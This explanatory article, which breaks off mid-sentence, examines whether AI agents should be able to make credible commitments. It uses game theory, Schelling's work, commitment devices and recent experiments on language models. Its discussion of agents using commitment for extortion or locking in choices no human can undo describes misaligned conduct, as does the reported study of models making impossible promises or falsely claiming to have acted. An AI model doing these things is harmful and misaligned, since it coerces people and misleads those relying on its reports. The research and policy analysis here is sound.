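# Whether AI agents should be given the ability to make credible commitments

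## What credible commitment is and why promoting it is disputed

A credible commitment is one that other parties expect its maker to honour. People make such commitments with contracts, deposits and reputations they don't want to lose, and economists and political scientists have studied how they work among people, firms and states since the 1950s. Researchers now also study such commitments by AI agents, which are software that negotiates, trades or otherwise acts for a principal (the person, firm or state it works for). An agent that could bind itself would be easier to trust but also harder to defy, so researchers disagree about whether to promote the ability.

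### A dilemma that talk cannot solve

The usual starting point is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without first seeing the other's choice. Each cell below lists Row's payoff first, then Column's.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Row does better by defecting in either case, and the same is true for Column. So both defect and each gets 1, when each could have gotten 3 if both had cooperated.

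*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) points out that better understanding or communication would not help the players here, because both already know everything about the game. Even if Row promises to cooperate and Column believes it, Column still earns 5 by defecting and only 3 by cooperating.

Row could instead bind itself to cooperate if and only if Column cooperates. Column could then no longer reach the cell worth 5. It would get 3 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so it would cooperate, and Row would also get 3. Only one of the two players needs the ability to commit. The commitment has to be conditional, because if Row bound itself to cooperate whatever Column did, Column would defect and Row would get nothing. Row's move also needs some way to depend on Column's, and one proposal is to have programs read each other's code before they act.

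### What makes a commitment credible

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) defines commitment and credibility in a way that fits people and machines equally well. An actor makes a commitment when it binds itself to a course of action, so that departing from it is impossible or would harm the actor. The commitment is credible when others believe the actor will follow through.

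People may believe a party that has not bound itself to anything, as they do when a bluff succeeds, or fail to notice that a party has bound itself. The economist Thomas Schelling saw both problems in America's Cold War promise to defend its allies. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), he observed that announcing an intention to fight did not give the United States that intention, and that even a sincere announcement might fail to convince Moscow.

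A commitment device is anything that binds a party to its commitment. Dafoe and colleagues distinguish soft devices, which change the party's incentives (for example, with a penalty for breaking its word), from hard devices, which remove options. The difference is easiest to see in a Prisoner's Dilemma where the players move in turn. Row promises to cooperate if Column does, then Column moves, then Row. If Column trusts the promise and cooperates, Row gets 5 for breaking its word and 3 for keeping it, so Row breaks it. Column can work this out beforehand, so it defects, and both players again get 1.

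Game theorists call an outcome that holds up under this sort of looking ahead a subgame-perfect equilibrium. It is a set of strategies in which nobody relies on a threat or promise that its maker would not carry out when the time came, so no such equilibrium can depend on Row's bare promise.

A soft device, such as a deposit, can make Row's promise credible. If Row forfeits more than 2 points by defecting on a cooperator, defecting earns it less than 3 and it prefers to keep its word. A hard device would remove the option of defecting on a cooperator. With either device, Column can safely cooperate, and 3 points each becomes the subgame-perfect outcome. Row needs no device for the other half of its rule, defecting on a defector, because it prefers 1 point to 0 anyway. A deposit just large enough to deter Row from defecting for a gain of 2 points would not deter it if the gain were 10. A hard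 device prevents defection however large the gain, even if Row has a good reason to change course that nobody foresaw.

Commitments also differ in who has to agree to them. One party can make a unilateral commitment alone. For example, a large shop might sign up early as the anchor tenant of a new development, which changes what every other shop expects. A multilateral commitment, such as a legal contract, takes effect only when all the parties consent. Either kind can be conditional, meaning its content depends on what others do or commit to. Dafoe and colleagues think unilateral conditional commitments are much harder to construct than unconditional ones, probably because the maker has to bind itself to more complicated behaviour.

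The distinction between unilateral and multilateral commitments is sometimes unclear. One example is the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact, under which American states pledge their electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote if enough other states do the same. Each state makes its own conditional commitment, but together the pledges amount to one joint, unconditional commitment.

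### Winning at Chicken

Commitment is less clearly good in the game of Chicken. Two drivers speed towards each other down the middle of a road, and each can swerve or keep going straight.

| | Column swerves | Column goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Row swerves** | 5, 5 | 2, 8 |
| **Row goes straight** | 8, 2 | −20, −20 |

Suppose Row throws its steering wheel out of the window while Column is watching. Row can now only go straight. Column gets 2 by swerving and −20 by going straight, so it swerves, and Row gets 8 because it made itself unable to swerve.

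In the textbook chapter *Strategic moves and commitment*, Collins uses the common example of a driver who throws out the steering wheel to show how a move made beforehand changes the game. Collins adds that this sort of commitment must be observable and irreversible. If nobody sees the driver throw out the wheel, the driver has only lost the ability to steer, and a driver with a spare wheel under the seat can replace it and steer again.

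The reasoning behind the trick comes from Schelling, who borrowed the legal doctrine of the "last clear chance", under which the party who had the final opportunity to avoid an accident is responsible for it. In strategy, he argued, when both sides dread a collision, the advantage often goes to the side that leaves that opportunity to the other. For example, if an army has a bridge behind it, an enemy who expects it to retreat may keep advancing until retreat is the sensible choice. Once the army burns the bridge, the enemy has to decide how to respond to an opponent that can only fight. Schelling found the same principle in Xenophon, who placed his Greeks with their backs to an impassable ravine to deter an attack, and left the enemy a way out when he had to attack.

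Schelling recalled in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* (1993), a short retrospective note, that he hit on the idea in graduate school while reading reviews of a famous book on game theory, which he had not read. He quoted his early formulation: "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself".

The two games show why this power gets a mixed reception. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Row's commitment raises the players' combined payoff from 2 to 6. In Chicken, the combined payoff is 10 if both drivers swerve, and it is still 10 if Row throws out the steering wheel and Column swerves. Row's commitment only moves 3 points from Column to Row, and it does so by risking a crash.

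### Where the dispute comes from

For AI, the question grew out of a research programme called cooperative AI, which Dafoe and colleagues, mainly at DeepMind and the University of Oxford, set out in 2020. They wanted the field to study how machines and people could find ways to improve their joint welfare, and they named four capabilities this would require: understanding other agents, communicating with them, making commitments, and building institutions such as norms and legal systems. They included commitment because understanding and communication only supply missing information, and cooperation can fail even when no information is missing.

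One of their examples is a self-driving car trying to cross several lanes in heavy traffic. The car beside it would make room, but only if the first car commits to moving on instead of staying in the gap. If the cars can't make or accept such a commitment, both may be worse off.

Machines may be better than people at making credible commitments. Hammond and colleagues give the example of an AI system that commits to erasing any private information someone reveals to it. People cannot forget on purpose, so the same promise from a person is less credible. Hammond and colleagues also suggest that an autonomous agent could itself serve as the commitment device, carrying out instructions with conditions too complex for an ordinary contract.

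Alongside their recommendation, Dafoe and colleagues warned that commitment is often essential for credible threats as well as credible promises. A promise is a commitment to do something the other party wants if it does its part, and a threat is a commitment to harm the other party if it does not comply. Political scientists have long treated the two together. For example, *Bargaining and Dynamic Commitment* (Slantchev, 2005), a set of lecture notes on international relations, introduces credible commitment as the ability to make credible promises and threats.

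Coercion is getting something from another party through threats or force. Dafoe and colleagues noted that cooperation at least benefits those who take part, whereas coercion may not do even that. They hypothesised that broad gains in cooperative ability do more good than harm. They also asked, without answering, whether commitment devices that need several parties' consent might favour cooperation more than those one party can use alone.

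Writing for the Cooperative AI Foundation five years later, Hammond and colleagues put it more bluntly, calling the ability to make credible commitments "dual-use", a term from Cold War export controls for goods with both civilian and military uses. They argue that agents nobody can trust will miss out on mutual gains, and that in a high-stakes situation the mistrust may end in conflict. They also warn that agents able to bind themselves may use the ability for extortion, or may lock themselves into a mistake that no human can undo. The foundation's teaching material, *Back-fire Risks*, lists credible commitment as its first example of a dual-use capability, before the abilities to reason about other minds and to punish.

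Nobody in this literature denies that commitment can both help and harm. The disagreement is over how the benefits compare with the harms, and whether anyone can promote the helpful uses without also promoting the harmful ones.

### What promoting the ability would mean

Developing the helpful uses first would be an example of differential technological development, which means speeding up technologies that reduce risk relative to those that raise it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed the idea in 2002. The Cooperative AI Foundation explains it with cars and seat belts. The number of road deaths depends partly on how long fast cars exist before seat belts do, so a society that can influence the order has a reason to develop seat belts early.

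In *Differential technology development* (2022), Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues developed the idea for a policy audience, using low-emission energy as their example of a technology whose timing matters. They argued that it may be worth delaying or halting a technology that raises a risk while advancing others that defend against the risk, make the technology safer, or replace it. Governments can do this through research funding and regulation, philanthropists through what they choose to support, and companies through their own policies. The approach requires that somebody can foresee what a technology will do and that somebody can change when it arrives. Sandbrink and colleagues concluded that both are sometimes possible. The journal version, Sandbrink's *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), renamed the approach and kept that conclusion.

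Many of the "technologies" at issue here are methods or institutions. Escrow services and standard-form contracts, for example, are both commitment devices. In *differential technology development preprint on the concept*, a forum post announcing their paper, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues saw merit in defining technology broadly enough to include methods and the design of institutions. Under a narrow definition, differential technology development would not cover much of what follows.

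A decision to promote commitment would give researchers a fairly specific list of tools to build. Dafoe and colleagues mention languages for writing commitments that machines can execute, algorithms that find the best course of action to commit to, and methods for predicting how others will respond. Funders would pay for this work ahead of competing research. Engineers would build the infrastructure, such as trusted hardware and "smart contracts" (agreements that a program carries out), so that agents could bind themselves to one another without a central authority. Most of these tools could also be used for harm. For example, an algorithm that works out which commitment will earn a seller the most could do the same for an extortionist.

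Hammond and colleagues expect people to have their own reasons to build AI agents that can make credible commitments, so deciding against giving agents this ability would not prevent its development. It would mean choosing not to speed up that development, and perhaps setting limits. Hammond and colleagues propose determining which kinds of commitments AI agents may make and in which domains, and keeping humans in the loop where the stakes are high, as existing efforts to keep AI out of the nuclear chain of command try to do.

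Saying no would also shift money and effort towards sources of trust that do not depend on binding devices. Hammond and colleagues suggest giving agents unique identifiers so that they can build reputations, setting rules on who is liable for the harm an agent does, and monitoring agents in ways that respect privacy. These are not perfectly safe either, because an agent could build a reputation for carrying out its threats, although it would have to accept the losses from doing so and escape punishment.

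A middle position is to support some commitment devices and hold back others. For example, a funder might support contracts that need everyone's consent but turn down work on devices that one agent can use alone. Hammond and colleagues lean towards this kind of policy, though they concede that nobody will be able to separate the beneficial uses entirely from the harmful ones. The Cooperative AI Foundation says there is no clear answer yet about what such a policy should look like in cooperative AI, and notes that the value of seat belts may have been hard to see before the first car accidents. It advises researchers to weigh the risk each time they choose a direction or decide whether to publish, and to consult safety-minded colleagues first, because publication is often irreversible.

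## How one device serves both promises and threats

A fine is one of the simplest commitment devices. An agent announces what it will do, and a third party that nobody can bribe takes 2 points from it if it does something else. In the two games below, a seller uses this fine to win a buyer's trust, and an extortionist uses the same fine to frighten a target.

### The promise game

A buyer decides whether to pay a seller in advance. If the buyer pays, the seller either delivers the goods or keeps the money without delivering them. The last column gives the seller's payoff if it has announced that it will deliver and faces the fine for failing to.

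| What happens | Buyer | Seller, no fine | Seller, with fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer does not pay | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Buyer pays, seller delivers | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Buyer pays, seller keeps the money | −1 | 3 | 1 |

Game theorists solve a game like this by backward induction, which means working out the last decision first. Without the fine, a seller who has been paid gets 3 by keeping the money and not delivering, and 2 by delivering, so it keeps the money. The buyer foresees a loss of 1 and does not pay, so both get 0. With the fine, keeping the money is worth only 1, so the seller delivers. The buyer can now safely pay, and each gets 2. The fine raises their combined payoff from 0 to 4, and the seller never has to pay it.

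### The threat game

Here a threatener demands 4 points from a target and announces that it will punish a refusal.

| What happens | Target | Threatener, no fine | Threatener, with fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target gives in | −4 | 4 | 4 |
| Target refuses, threatener punishes | −6 | −1 | −1 |
| Target refuses, threatener backs down | 0 | 0 | −2 |

Without the fine, the threatener would lose 1 point by punishing a refusal and gain nothing, so it would back down. The target knows this and refuses, and both get 0. With the fine, the threatener would lose 2 points by backing down but only 1 by punishing, so it would punish. The target gives in because it would rather lose 4 points than 6. The threatener gains what the target loses, so the total is 0 with or without the fine. If the target refuses anyway, perhaps because it never understood that the threat was real, the two lose 7 points between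 them.

The Effective Altruism Foundation, in its research agenda on cooperation and conflict among advanced AI systems, uses a game like this to explain why a threat without a commitment device cannot be part of a subgame-perfect equilibrium. It also notes that people often carry out such threats anyway. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split some money, and the other can accept or leave both with nothing. People typically reject unfair splits, even though they lose money by doing so. AI systems with people in the loop, or with humanlike habits picked up in training, might also carry out threats without a device, so withholding commitment devices would not remove every credible threat.

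In both games, a fine works if it is above 1 point and fails if it is below. The thresholds match because of the numbers chosen here. In general, a promise needs a fine larger than the gain from cheating, and a threat needs one larger than what the agent loses by punishing. A cap on fines would therefore block only those threats that the agent would lose a lot by carrying out. It would barely constrain an agent that could punish its target by publishing a stolen file and lose almost nothing by doing so.

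### What Schelling saw in common, and what he saw as different

In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) imagined a man who would pay up to $20,000 for a house. The man makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Paying more would now leave him worse off than if he didn't buy the house, so the seller has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale. The bet works like the fine in the two games.

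Schelling developed the analysis in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980), first published in 1960. He defined a threat as a declaration that, if a certain event occurs, one will do something that one would then plainly prefer not to do. He suggested the word "warning" for cases where the speaker would have reason to act anyway, such as telling a trespasser that one will call the police. In these terms, the fine turns a threat into a warning. Once the threatener stands to lose 2 points by backing down, it does better to punish a refusal, and it only has to make the target aware of this.

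His example of a promise was the right to be sued, a legal privilege of corporations that sounds like a burden. A firm that nobody could sue would struggle to borrow money or sign a contract, because its partners would have no way to make it keep its promises.

In the lecture notes *National Security Strategy*, Slantchev (2014) discusses three ways to make either a promise or a threat credible: reducing one's own freedom of action, changing one's future payoffs, and manipulating risk.

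Promises and threats do differ in when their maker bears a loss. Schelling wrote that a promise "is costly when it succeeds, and a threat is costly when it ...". When the seller's promise works, the seller hands over the goods and gets 1 point less than it would have by cheating a trusting buyer. When the threatener's threat works, the threatener collects 4 points without doing anything, and it bears the loss from punishing only if the target refuses.

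This gives someone making a promise a reason to offer no more than necessary. Schelling noted that if the favour is too large and cannot be divided, they can offer a chance of receiving it instead. A threatener has less reason for moderation. A target that would give in to avoid losing 6 points would also give in to avoid losing 600, and if it does, the threatener loses nothing extra by having made the larger threat. Schelling allowed, however, that larger threats may take more resources to prepare and that any threat may fail.

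A threat can be worth making even when the target will probably refuse. Suppose the target refuses with probability P, for reasons the threatener cannot foresee. The threatener's expected payoff is then 4(1 − P) − P, or 4 − 5P, which is positive unless at least four in five targets refuse. The two parties together lose 7P on average. If half of all targets refuse, the threatener gains an average of 1.5 points per attempt, while the two parties together lose an average of 3.5.

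Klein and O'Flaherty (1993), in *A game-theoretic rendering of promises and threats*, later put some of Schelling's ideas into formal game theory. *Credible Threats* (2025) identifies commitment power as the focus of that earlier work and bases its own account partly on what players believe. In formal terms, a player who moves second can commit to a rule that fixes its response to each move the other player might make. A successful promise requires the player to carry out a response it would rather not make, while a successful threat does not, because the other player avoids the move that would trigger that response.

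### Who gains from the power to commit

Most general results about the value of commitment concern the player who commits. Von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, compared ordinary two-player games with versions in which one player, the leader, commits to a strategy, possibly a random mixture of actions, and the other then gives its best reply. They found that the leader's payoffs, taken as a set, are at least as high as its payoffs in the ordinary game's Nash equilibria, where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. The same holds for correlated equilibria, where the players can base their choices on signals from a common source. The rough intuition is that the leader could always commit to the strategy it would have played anyway.

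Letchford, Korzhyk and Conitzer, in *On the Value of Commitment* (2013), asked how much the leader can gain by committing either to a single action or to a random mixture of actions.

The fine can help or hurt the other player. With it in place, the buyer gains 2 points in the promise game, while the target loses 4 in the threat game. The player who commits gains in both games, but the two players' combined total rises by 4 in the promise game and stays the same in the threat game.

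More flexible commitment can even make a promise worse for its recipient. Suppose the seller can commit to delivering with probability p, using a lottery that the buyer can check. A buyer who pays can expect 2p − (1 − p), or 3p − 1, so it will pay as long as p is above one third. The seller can then expect 2p + 3(1 − p), or 3 − p, which is higher when p is lower, so it sets p only slightly above one third. The seller gets almost 2.67 points and the buyer almost nothing. Their total of about 2.67 is better than no trade but well below the 4 points they get with the simple fine.

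*On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* (2016) helps explain why commitment in Chicken only moves points from one driver to the other. It shows that in "non-degenerate" games, which are roughly those without awkward ties, if the leader's best commitment is a single action, that action and the follower's best reply already form a Nash equilibrium of the ordinary game. Otherwise the leader would have a better response to the follower's action, and could improve on its supposed best commitment by mixing in a little of that response without changing the follower's reply. In Chicken, one driver going straight while the other swerves is already an equilibrium, so throwing out the steering wheel only settles which driver gets to go straight.

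These results also assume that the leader chooses its commitment freely. Schelling described people who are safer because they cannot commit. The secret ballot makes it harder for voters to sell their votes, but it also protects them from threats, because they cannot prove how they voted. In one of Schelling's games, being able to bind himself hurts a player because his opponent can threaten him into making a commitment he does not want. If everyone knows that an AI agent can bind itself, others could threaten it in the same way.

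### Threats that support cooperation

Threats can move points around or destroy them, but they can also serve the same purpose as the seller's promise, which complicates the case against them. Suppose the promise game has no fine for the seller, but a cheated buyer can spend 1 point to make the seller lose 3. Without a commitment device, the buyer would not do this, since it would go from −1 to −2 and gain nothing. The seller knows that and would keep the money, so the buyer does not pay.

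Now suppose the buyer faces the 2-point fine if it fails to retaliate against a cheat. Retaliating leaves it with −2 and holding back leaves it with −3, so it would retaliate. A seller that kept the money would end up with 0, so it delivers and gets 2. The buyer's commitment is a threat by Schelling's definition, yet it creates the same 4 points of joint gain as the seller's promise. It also works the same way as extortion, because the fine makes it worthwhile to carry out a punishment that also hurts the punisher.

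Much of law enforcement relies on threats like this. A prosecution may well cost more than the offence was worth, but the prospect of it can still deter people. Schelling used the threat of prosecution as evidence against the view that a threat is plausible only if it would hurt the target more than the person making it, a view Slantchev also rejects.

Victims may need threats as well. In another of Schelling's examples, a man with a gun and six bullets holds up twenty people. They can overpower him if they are willing to lose six people. They can also defeat him without losing anyone if they can visibly commit to attacking him unless he surrenders and to sparing him if he does. He can stop them if he can commit to shoot no matter what they threaten.

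The twenty people need the promise as much as the threat, because a man who expects them to kill him anyway has no reason to surrender. Similarly, a family will not pay a ransom to kidnappers unless it believes that paying will bring the hostage home. So a device that could support only promises would still be useful to an extortionist. Hammond and colleagues give the example of an AI system that can commit to erasing private information. A blackmailer with that ability could guarantee that a victim who paid once would never have to pay again, and more victims might then pay.

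### Offers, threats and the baseline

Many people would distinguish a promise from a threat by whether it leaves the other party better or worse off, but that depends on which outcome counts as zero. In the threat game, the target gets −4 by giving in, −6 if it refuses and the threatener punishes it, and 0 if it refuses and the threatener backs down. Adding 6 to each of these payoffs makes them 2, 0 and 6. The solution stays the same, because adding the same amount to all of a player's payoffs never changes which option it prefers. But giving in now looks like a trade that leaves the target 2 points better off than no deal, so we can't tell from the payoffs alone which description is right.

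In his 1969 essay *Coercion*, the philosopher Robert Nozick distinguished threats from offers by comparing a proposal with the normal or expected course of events. A threat would make the consequences of refusing worse than they would be in that course of events, and an offer would make the consequences of accepting better. "Expected" can mean what will probably happen or what morality requires. In one of his cases, a slave owner who beats a slave every morning proposes to skip tomorrow's beating if the slave does something for him. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with how the owner ought to behave. Nozick thought that when the two baselines differ, the right one to use is whichever the recipient of the proposal would prefer, which makes the slave owner's proposal a threat.

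Another test is to ask how the target would have fared without the other party. This works in the threat game, where the target would have had 0, but it works poorly when a lifeguard demands money before saving a drowning swimmer. The swimmer would have drowned without the lifeguard, so the demand would count as an offer, even though the lifeguard has a duty to help. An AI agent checking a proposed contract would face the same difficulty, because it might read every condition and payment correctly and still not know what each party was entitled to before the contract existed.

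### Whether a test of the device could tell them apart

A regulator, or a company that runs a platform for AI agents, might hope to avoid these judgements by approving only certain kinds of device. Limiting the size of fines would not work, as the two games showed. Schelling considered defining a promise as a commitment that the other party can choose to enforce or release, and this may be a better basis for approval.

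This test works well in the two original games. If the buyer can cancel the seller's fine, it has no reason to do so after paying, so the seller still delivers. If the target can cancel the threatener's fine, it will refuse the demand and then cancel the fine. The threatener can then back down without a fine, which it prefers to losing 1 point by punishing, so the threat is worthless from the start. A platform that let the affected party cancel any commitment would support the seller's promise without supporting the threatener's threat.

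The rule would also let the seller cancel the cheated buyer's commitment to retaliate. And it would leave the blackmailer's guarantee of erasure in place, since a victim who has paid wants it to hold. Schelling noticed a partial remedy for such cases. If the victim can renounce the blackmailer's promise before the threat is firmly in place, the victim gains nothing by giving in, and the threat loses its force.

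Hard devices are a more serious problem for the test, because there is no fine to cancel once an agent has permanently removed its own ability to back down. Schelling conceded that his definition fails when someone achieves the effect of a promise through an irreversible act. He concluded that it was probably best to treat promises and threats as two aspects of one tactic, which he called "selective and conditional self-commitment".

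Checking commitments one at a time would also miss some threats. Schelling described two games that give no one a chance to make a threat when played separately. When the same people play both together, one player can threaten to spoil the outcome both want in the first game unless the other gives way in the second. A commitment device that looks harmless in one market could therefore support extortion in another.

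Governments have often tried to control how commitments are used by refusing to enforce contracts for purposes they want to discourage. Schelling's examples include gambling debts, agreements in restraint of trade, and liquor deliveries during Prohibition. But he pointed out that this can give great power to anyone else who can enforce agreements. Liquor sellers could not protect their labels during Prohibition, so only the bigger gangs could guarantee the quality of what they sold, which helped them monopolise the business. Refusing to enforce a contract would have even less effect on AI agents that could carry out its penalties without a court.

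## How AI agents could bind themselves, and whether today's models keep their word

When an AI agent promises to deliver goods, it draws on four abilities that the word "commitment" tends to lump together: binding itself, for instance by locking up a deposit; getting the buyer to believe it; carrying out the promise; and choosing well what to promise. Choosing well means not promising goods it cannot get and not accepting terms that will ruin its principal.

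An agent can have any of these abilities without the others. Some agents will keep their promises out of habit, without a deposit, and an agent with a large deposit at stake can still make a foolish promise. Commitment devices mostly help agents bind themselves and be believed, while experiments on today's language models mostly measure whether the models do what they said they would. A model that breaks its word in an experiment might therefore keep it if a commitment device gave it a reason to.

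### Seven devices and three tests

In *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, Leskelä surveyed ways powerful AI systems might make themselves credible to one another. She wrote it for the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict involving advanced AI. She looked for a commitment device with three properties. It should be general enough to support many kinds of commitment. It should work however the AI is built, or at least suit the way developers are likely to build it. And what the agents give up to use it should be reasonable compared with what they stand to gain. None of the devices she considered obviously had all three properties.

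The table covers the main devices on her list, along with smart contracts and trusted hardware.

| Device | What does the binding | Who can undo it | How others check it | Can it carry conditions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readable source code | The agent's own program | Whoever can edit or swap the program | By reading it | Yes, any the program can compute |
| Fixed program acting for the agent | A separate, simpler program | Whoever controls the machine it runs on | By reading or testing it | Simple ones |
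| Smart contract | Code that holds money on a shared ledger | Nobody, unless the code gives someone that power | By reading the code | Yes, about facts that reach the ledger |
| Trusted hardware | A chip that seals off a program | Someone who breaks the seal or cuts the power | Through a signed report of what is running | Yes, any the program can compute |
| Trained disposition | Habits learned in training | Whoever can retrain, re-instruct or replace the agent | By testing it and studying its training | Yes, but unreliably |
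| Reputation | The prospect of losing future business | The agent, if it accepts that loss | By looking at its record | Yes, if observers can tell when they applied |
| Arbitrator | Nothing, unless it can also punish | Whoever controls the arbitrator | By trusting its verdict | Yes |

### Why learned models fit the readable-code picture badly

If an agent runs a fixed program that others can read, they can work out what the agent will do. The program can contain complicated conditions, including some about the other agent's program. The theory of program equilibrium starts from this possibility. Early writing on AI safety often assumed that advanced systems would have compact designs that another intelligent system could inspect this way.

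Developers adjust billions of numbers in training until a language model behaves acceptably, rather than writing its rules of behaviour. Someone with a copy of the model can read every number and still not know whether it will pay for a delivery next month. They could test the copy on many imagined deals, but the tests may miss the case that matters.

Leskelä expected advanced systems to be about as opaque as brains. Her example was the worm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons, yet researchers still mostly don't understand how they produce its behaviour. She also thought people might be better at being credible than separately trained AI systems, because people share an evolutionary history that adapted them to dealing with one another.

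Interpretability research could narrow the gap, but an explanation of a past decision may not predict what a model will do in a new negotiation, especially if the model has a reason to mislead. Leskelä also considered agents made of separate modules that others could inspect one at a time, but doubted this would work because the rest of the agent could misuse a trustworthy module. She saw more promise in capable agents redesigning themselves to be transparent, which they might do if it won them more trade. The first powerful systems would then be bad at making commitments and their successors much better. But even a transparent agent might have arranged something in its surroundings before letting anyone inspect it.

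The code that others inspect must also be the code the agent runs. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) notes that commitments based on readable programs face problems when others cannot inspect the whole program or when someone can change it after inspection.

### Handing the commitment to something simpler

An opaque agent could bind itself with a small program that others can understand, such as a script that releases a payment when a courier's tracking page shows a delivery. Leskelä thought such devices were powerful in particular cases but too crude for most of the contracts that agents would want, and bad at handling unforeseen events. A clever agent might also get around its own script by making the tracking page show a delivery that never happened.

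A smart contract makes this kind of program harder to tamper with by running it on a ledger that many computers maintain together. It could hold the 2-point fine from the promise game as a deposit and take it from a seller that does not deliver. But it cannot deliver the goods itself, and somebody has to report whether they arrived. Its code may also contain mistakes that attackers can exploit.

Trusted hardware addresses the worry that someone will swap the program. Schlegel and Sun describe processors with a sealed area that the machine's operating system cannot read or alter. The chip can also issue a signed report that lets outsiders verify which code is running inside. The protection slows language models by at most 7% on one recent generation of Nvidia chips. But researchers have broken into sealed areas, for example by measuring the timing of memory use.

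Schlegel and Sun are most interested in an agent's promise to forget. Someone selling information cannot safely let a buyer inspect it first, because the buyer would then have it without paying. A buyer's agent running in sealed hardware could inspect the information, decide whether to buy it, and retain none of it if it decided not to. Hammond and colleagues described a promise to erase private information, which the same method could make credible.

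Trusted hardware suits a promise to forget information because nobody has to predict what the agent will decide. A signed report can show which language model is running, but not how it will behave. The guarantees that Schlegel and Sun list cover secrecy, tampering and proof of what is running, but they don't oblige the owner to leave the machine on. Trusted hardware therefore offers less support for a promise to perform a service next year.

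### The principal behind the agent

Developers could also train agents to keep their word. This suits current AI well because developers already shape models through training. Such an agent could in principle keep any promise it can understand, but someone else usually controls the agent.

Suppose a firm sends an agent that would never cheat to play the seller in the promise game. Once the buyer has paid, the firm gets 2 points if the agent delivers and 3 if it keeps the money. The firm will therefore retrain the agent, rewrite its instructions or replace it if it can do so for less than 1 point. A buyer who foresees this will not pay, however sincere the agent is. Without some further mechanism, an agent can credibly promise only what its principal will have reason to let it do.

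This problem arises in the economic theory of strategic delegation, in which a principal benefits from sending a representative with different incentives. For example, owners might reward a manager for keeping the company in a market rather than for its profits. A rival considering entry would then expect a fight, even if the owners would rather give way. Leskelä repeats a caution from Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer that this works only if others already believe the principal will stick to the arrangement.

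A buyer could ask for a deposit from the firm itself, rely on a court to hold the firm liable, or insist that the agent run on hardware the firm cannot alter until the deal is over. Using such hardware takes away some of the firm's control over its agent, and people may have good reasons to keep the power to override an agent. Leskelä also considered training an agent for a single negotiation while the other side watches. She noted that carrying out the deal would probably still require a more general agent, which would bring back the problem of opacity.

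### Reputation

Reputation can restrain the principal as well as the agent, because a firm keeps its name when it changes its software. Suppose that after each trade in the promise game there is a probability δ of another, and that a cheated buyer never pays again. A seller that cheats gains 1 point now and loses 2 points in each later trade, for an expected loss of 2δ/(1 − δ), so it delivers if δ is at least one third. If one trade is ten times as large as the rest, cheating on it gains 10 points but the expected loss is unchanged, so the seller delivers only if δ is at least five sixths.

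This is why Leskelä thought reputation would be unreliable among agents with long-term plans. Most would want to be honest while the stakes were low, whatever they intended to do later, so a clean record is weak evidence of how an agent will behave when the stakes are high. If the winner of a contest might eliminate the other parties, it has no future dealings to protect.

Reputation also requires others to observe what happened and to use what they learn. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026) treats these as separate problems. In its repeated negotiation game, language-model agents can carry trust from one round into the next. The study tests whether they can spot a hidden adversary and measures how much of the potential benefit of that knowledge they fail to gain.

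### Arbitrators, and a possible bias towards promises

Leskelä suggests that agents that cannot understand one another might jointly build an arbitrator capable enough to understand them all. It would tell each party whether the other meant to keep its word, and it would not need to punish anyone. Because all the agents would help build it, no single agent could easily rig it. But it might need to be vastly more capable than the agents it judged, and to keep improving as they did, so it could take more resources than the deals were worth. Agents could instead use a network of trust, which would take fewer resources. If A and C cannot understand each other but both trust B, they can make a deal through B.

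Leskelä therefore thought that agents would find it much easier to commit to cooperation than to extortion when verifying a commitment takes effort from both sides. A trading partner has a reason to help check a promise, but the target of a threat can refuse to take part. She compared this with human law, under which a kidnapper could hardly hire a lawyer to draft an enforceable contract to kill the hostages. She made an exception for simple automatic devices, which suit destructive threats but may be too simple for a complicated trade.

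The argument is strongest for arbitrators. It is weaker for trusted hardware, because a target who received a signed report could easily check it and might find it hard to ignore. A public record of carrying out threats would also reach targets who never asked to see it. Whether the ability to commit favours promises over threats may therefore depend on which devices become common first.

### Promises that nothing can carry out

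Current models often make promises that no device holds them to, and sometimes promises they have no means of keeping. A chatbot that runs only when its user writes cannot send a reminder tomorrow morning, but it may say that it will. In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested this with 293 requests for reminders, callbacks and other later actions. They varied which tools the models had and checked whether each reply promised something the system could not do.

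Four small open models, with 8 to 14 billion parameters, were tested with no tools and no description of their situation. In 45.9% of replies, they either made a promise they couldn't keep or falsely claimed to have already done something. Most of these failures were impossible promises. OpenAI's much stronger GPT-6.1 Sol failed in 4.4% of replies, but it was also the judge, so it graded its own replies. The automatic checker tended to flag too much, but by Tang and colleagues' most cautious count, the small models still failed in at least 31.5% of replies.

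Telling the small models in a short paragraph that they could not act between messages cut their failures to 25.0%. When they had a scheduling tool, an equivalent paragraph made no difference, and they still failed to use the tool for 7.6% of the promises that needed it. Checking each reply and rewriting the bad ones worked better, but this removed the unsupported promise rather than scheduling the reminder. In these cases the models chose badly what to promise, and a model facing a penalty for breaking promises would still need to know which ones it could keep.

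### Keeping track of who is owed what

Even a feasible promise can go wrong when several people give the agent instructions. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in a simulated team chat. In each episode, the agent promised a colleague that it would do something once a condition was met, such as booking a room after the agenda was final. Someone then tried to cancel the request, and the experimenters recorded what the agent did when the condition was met.

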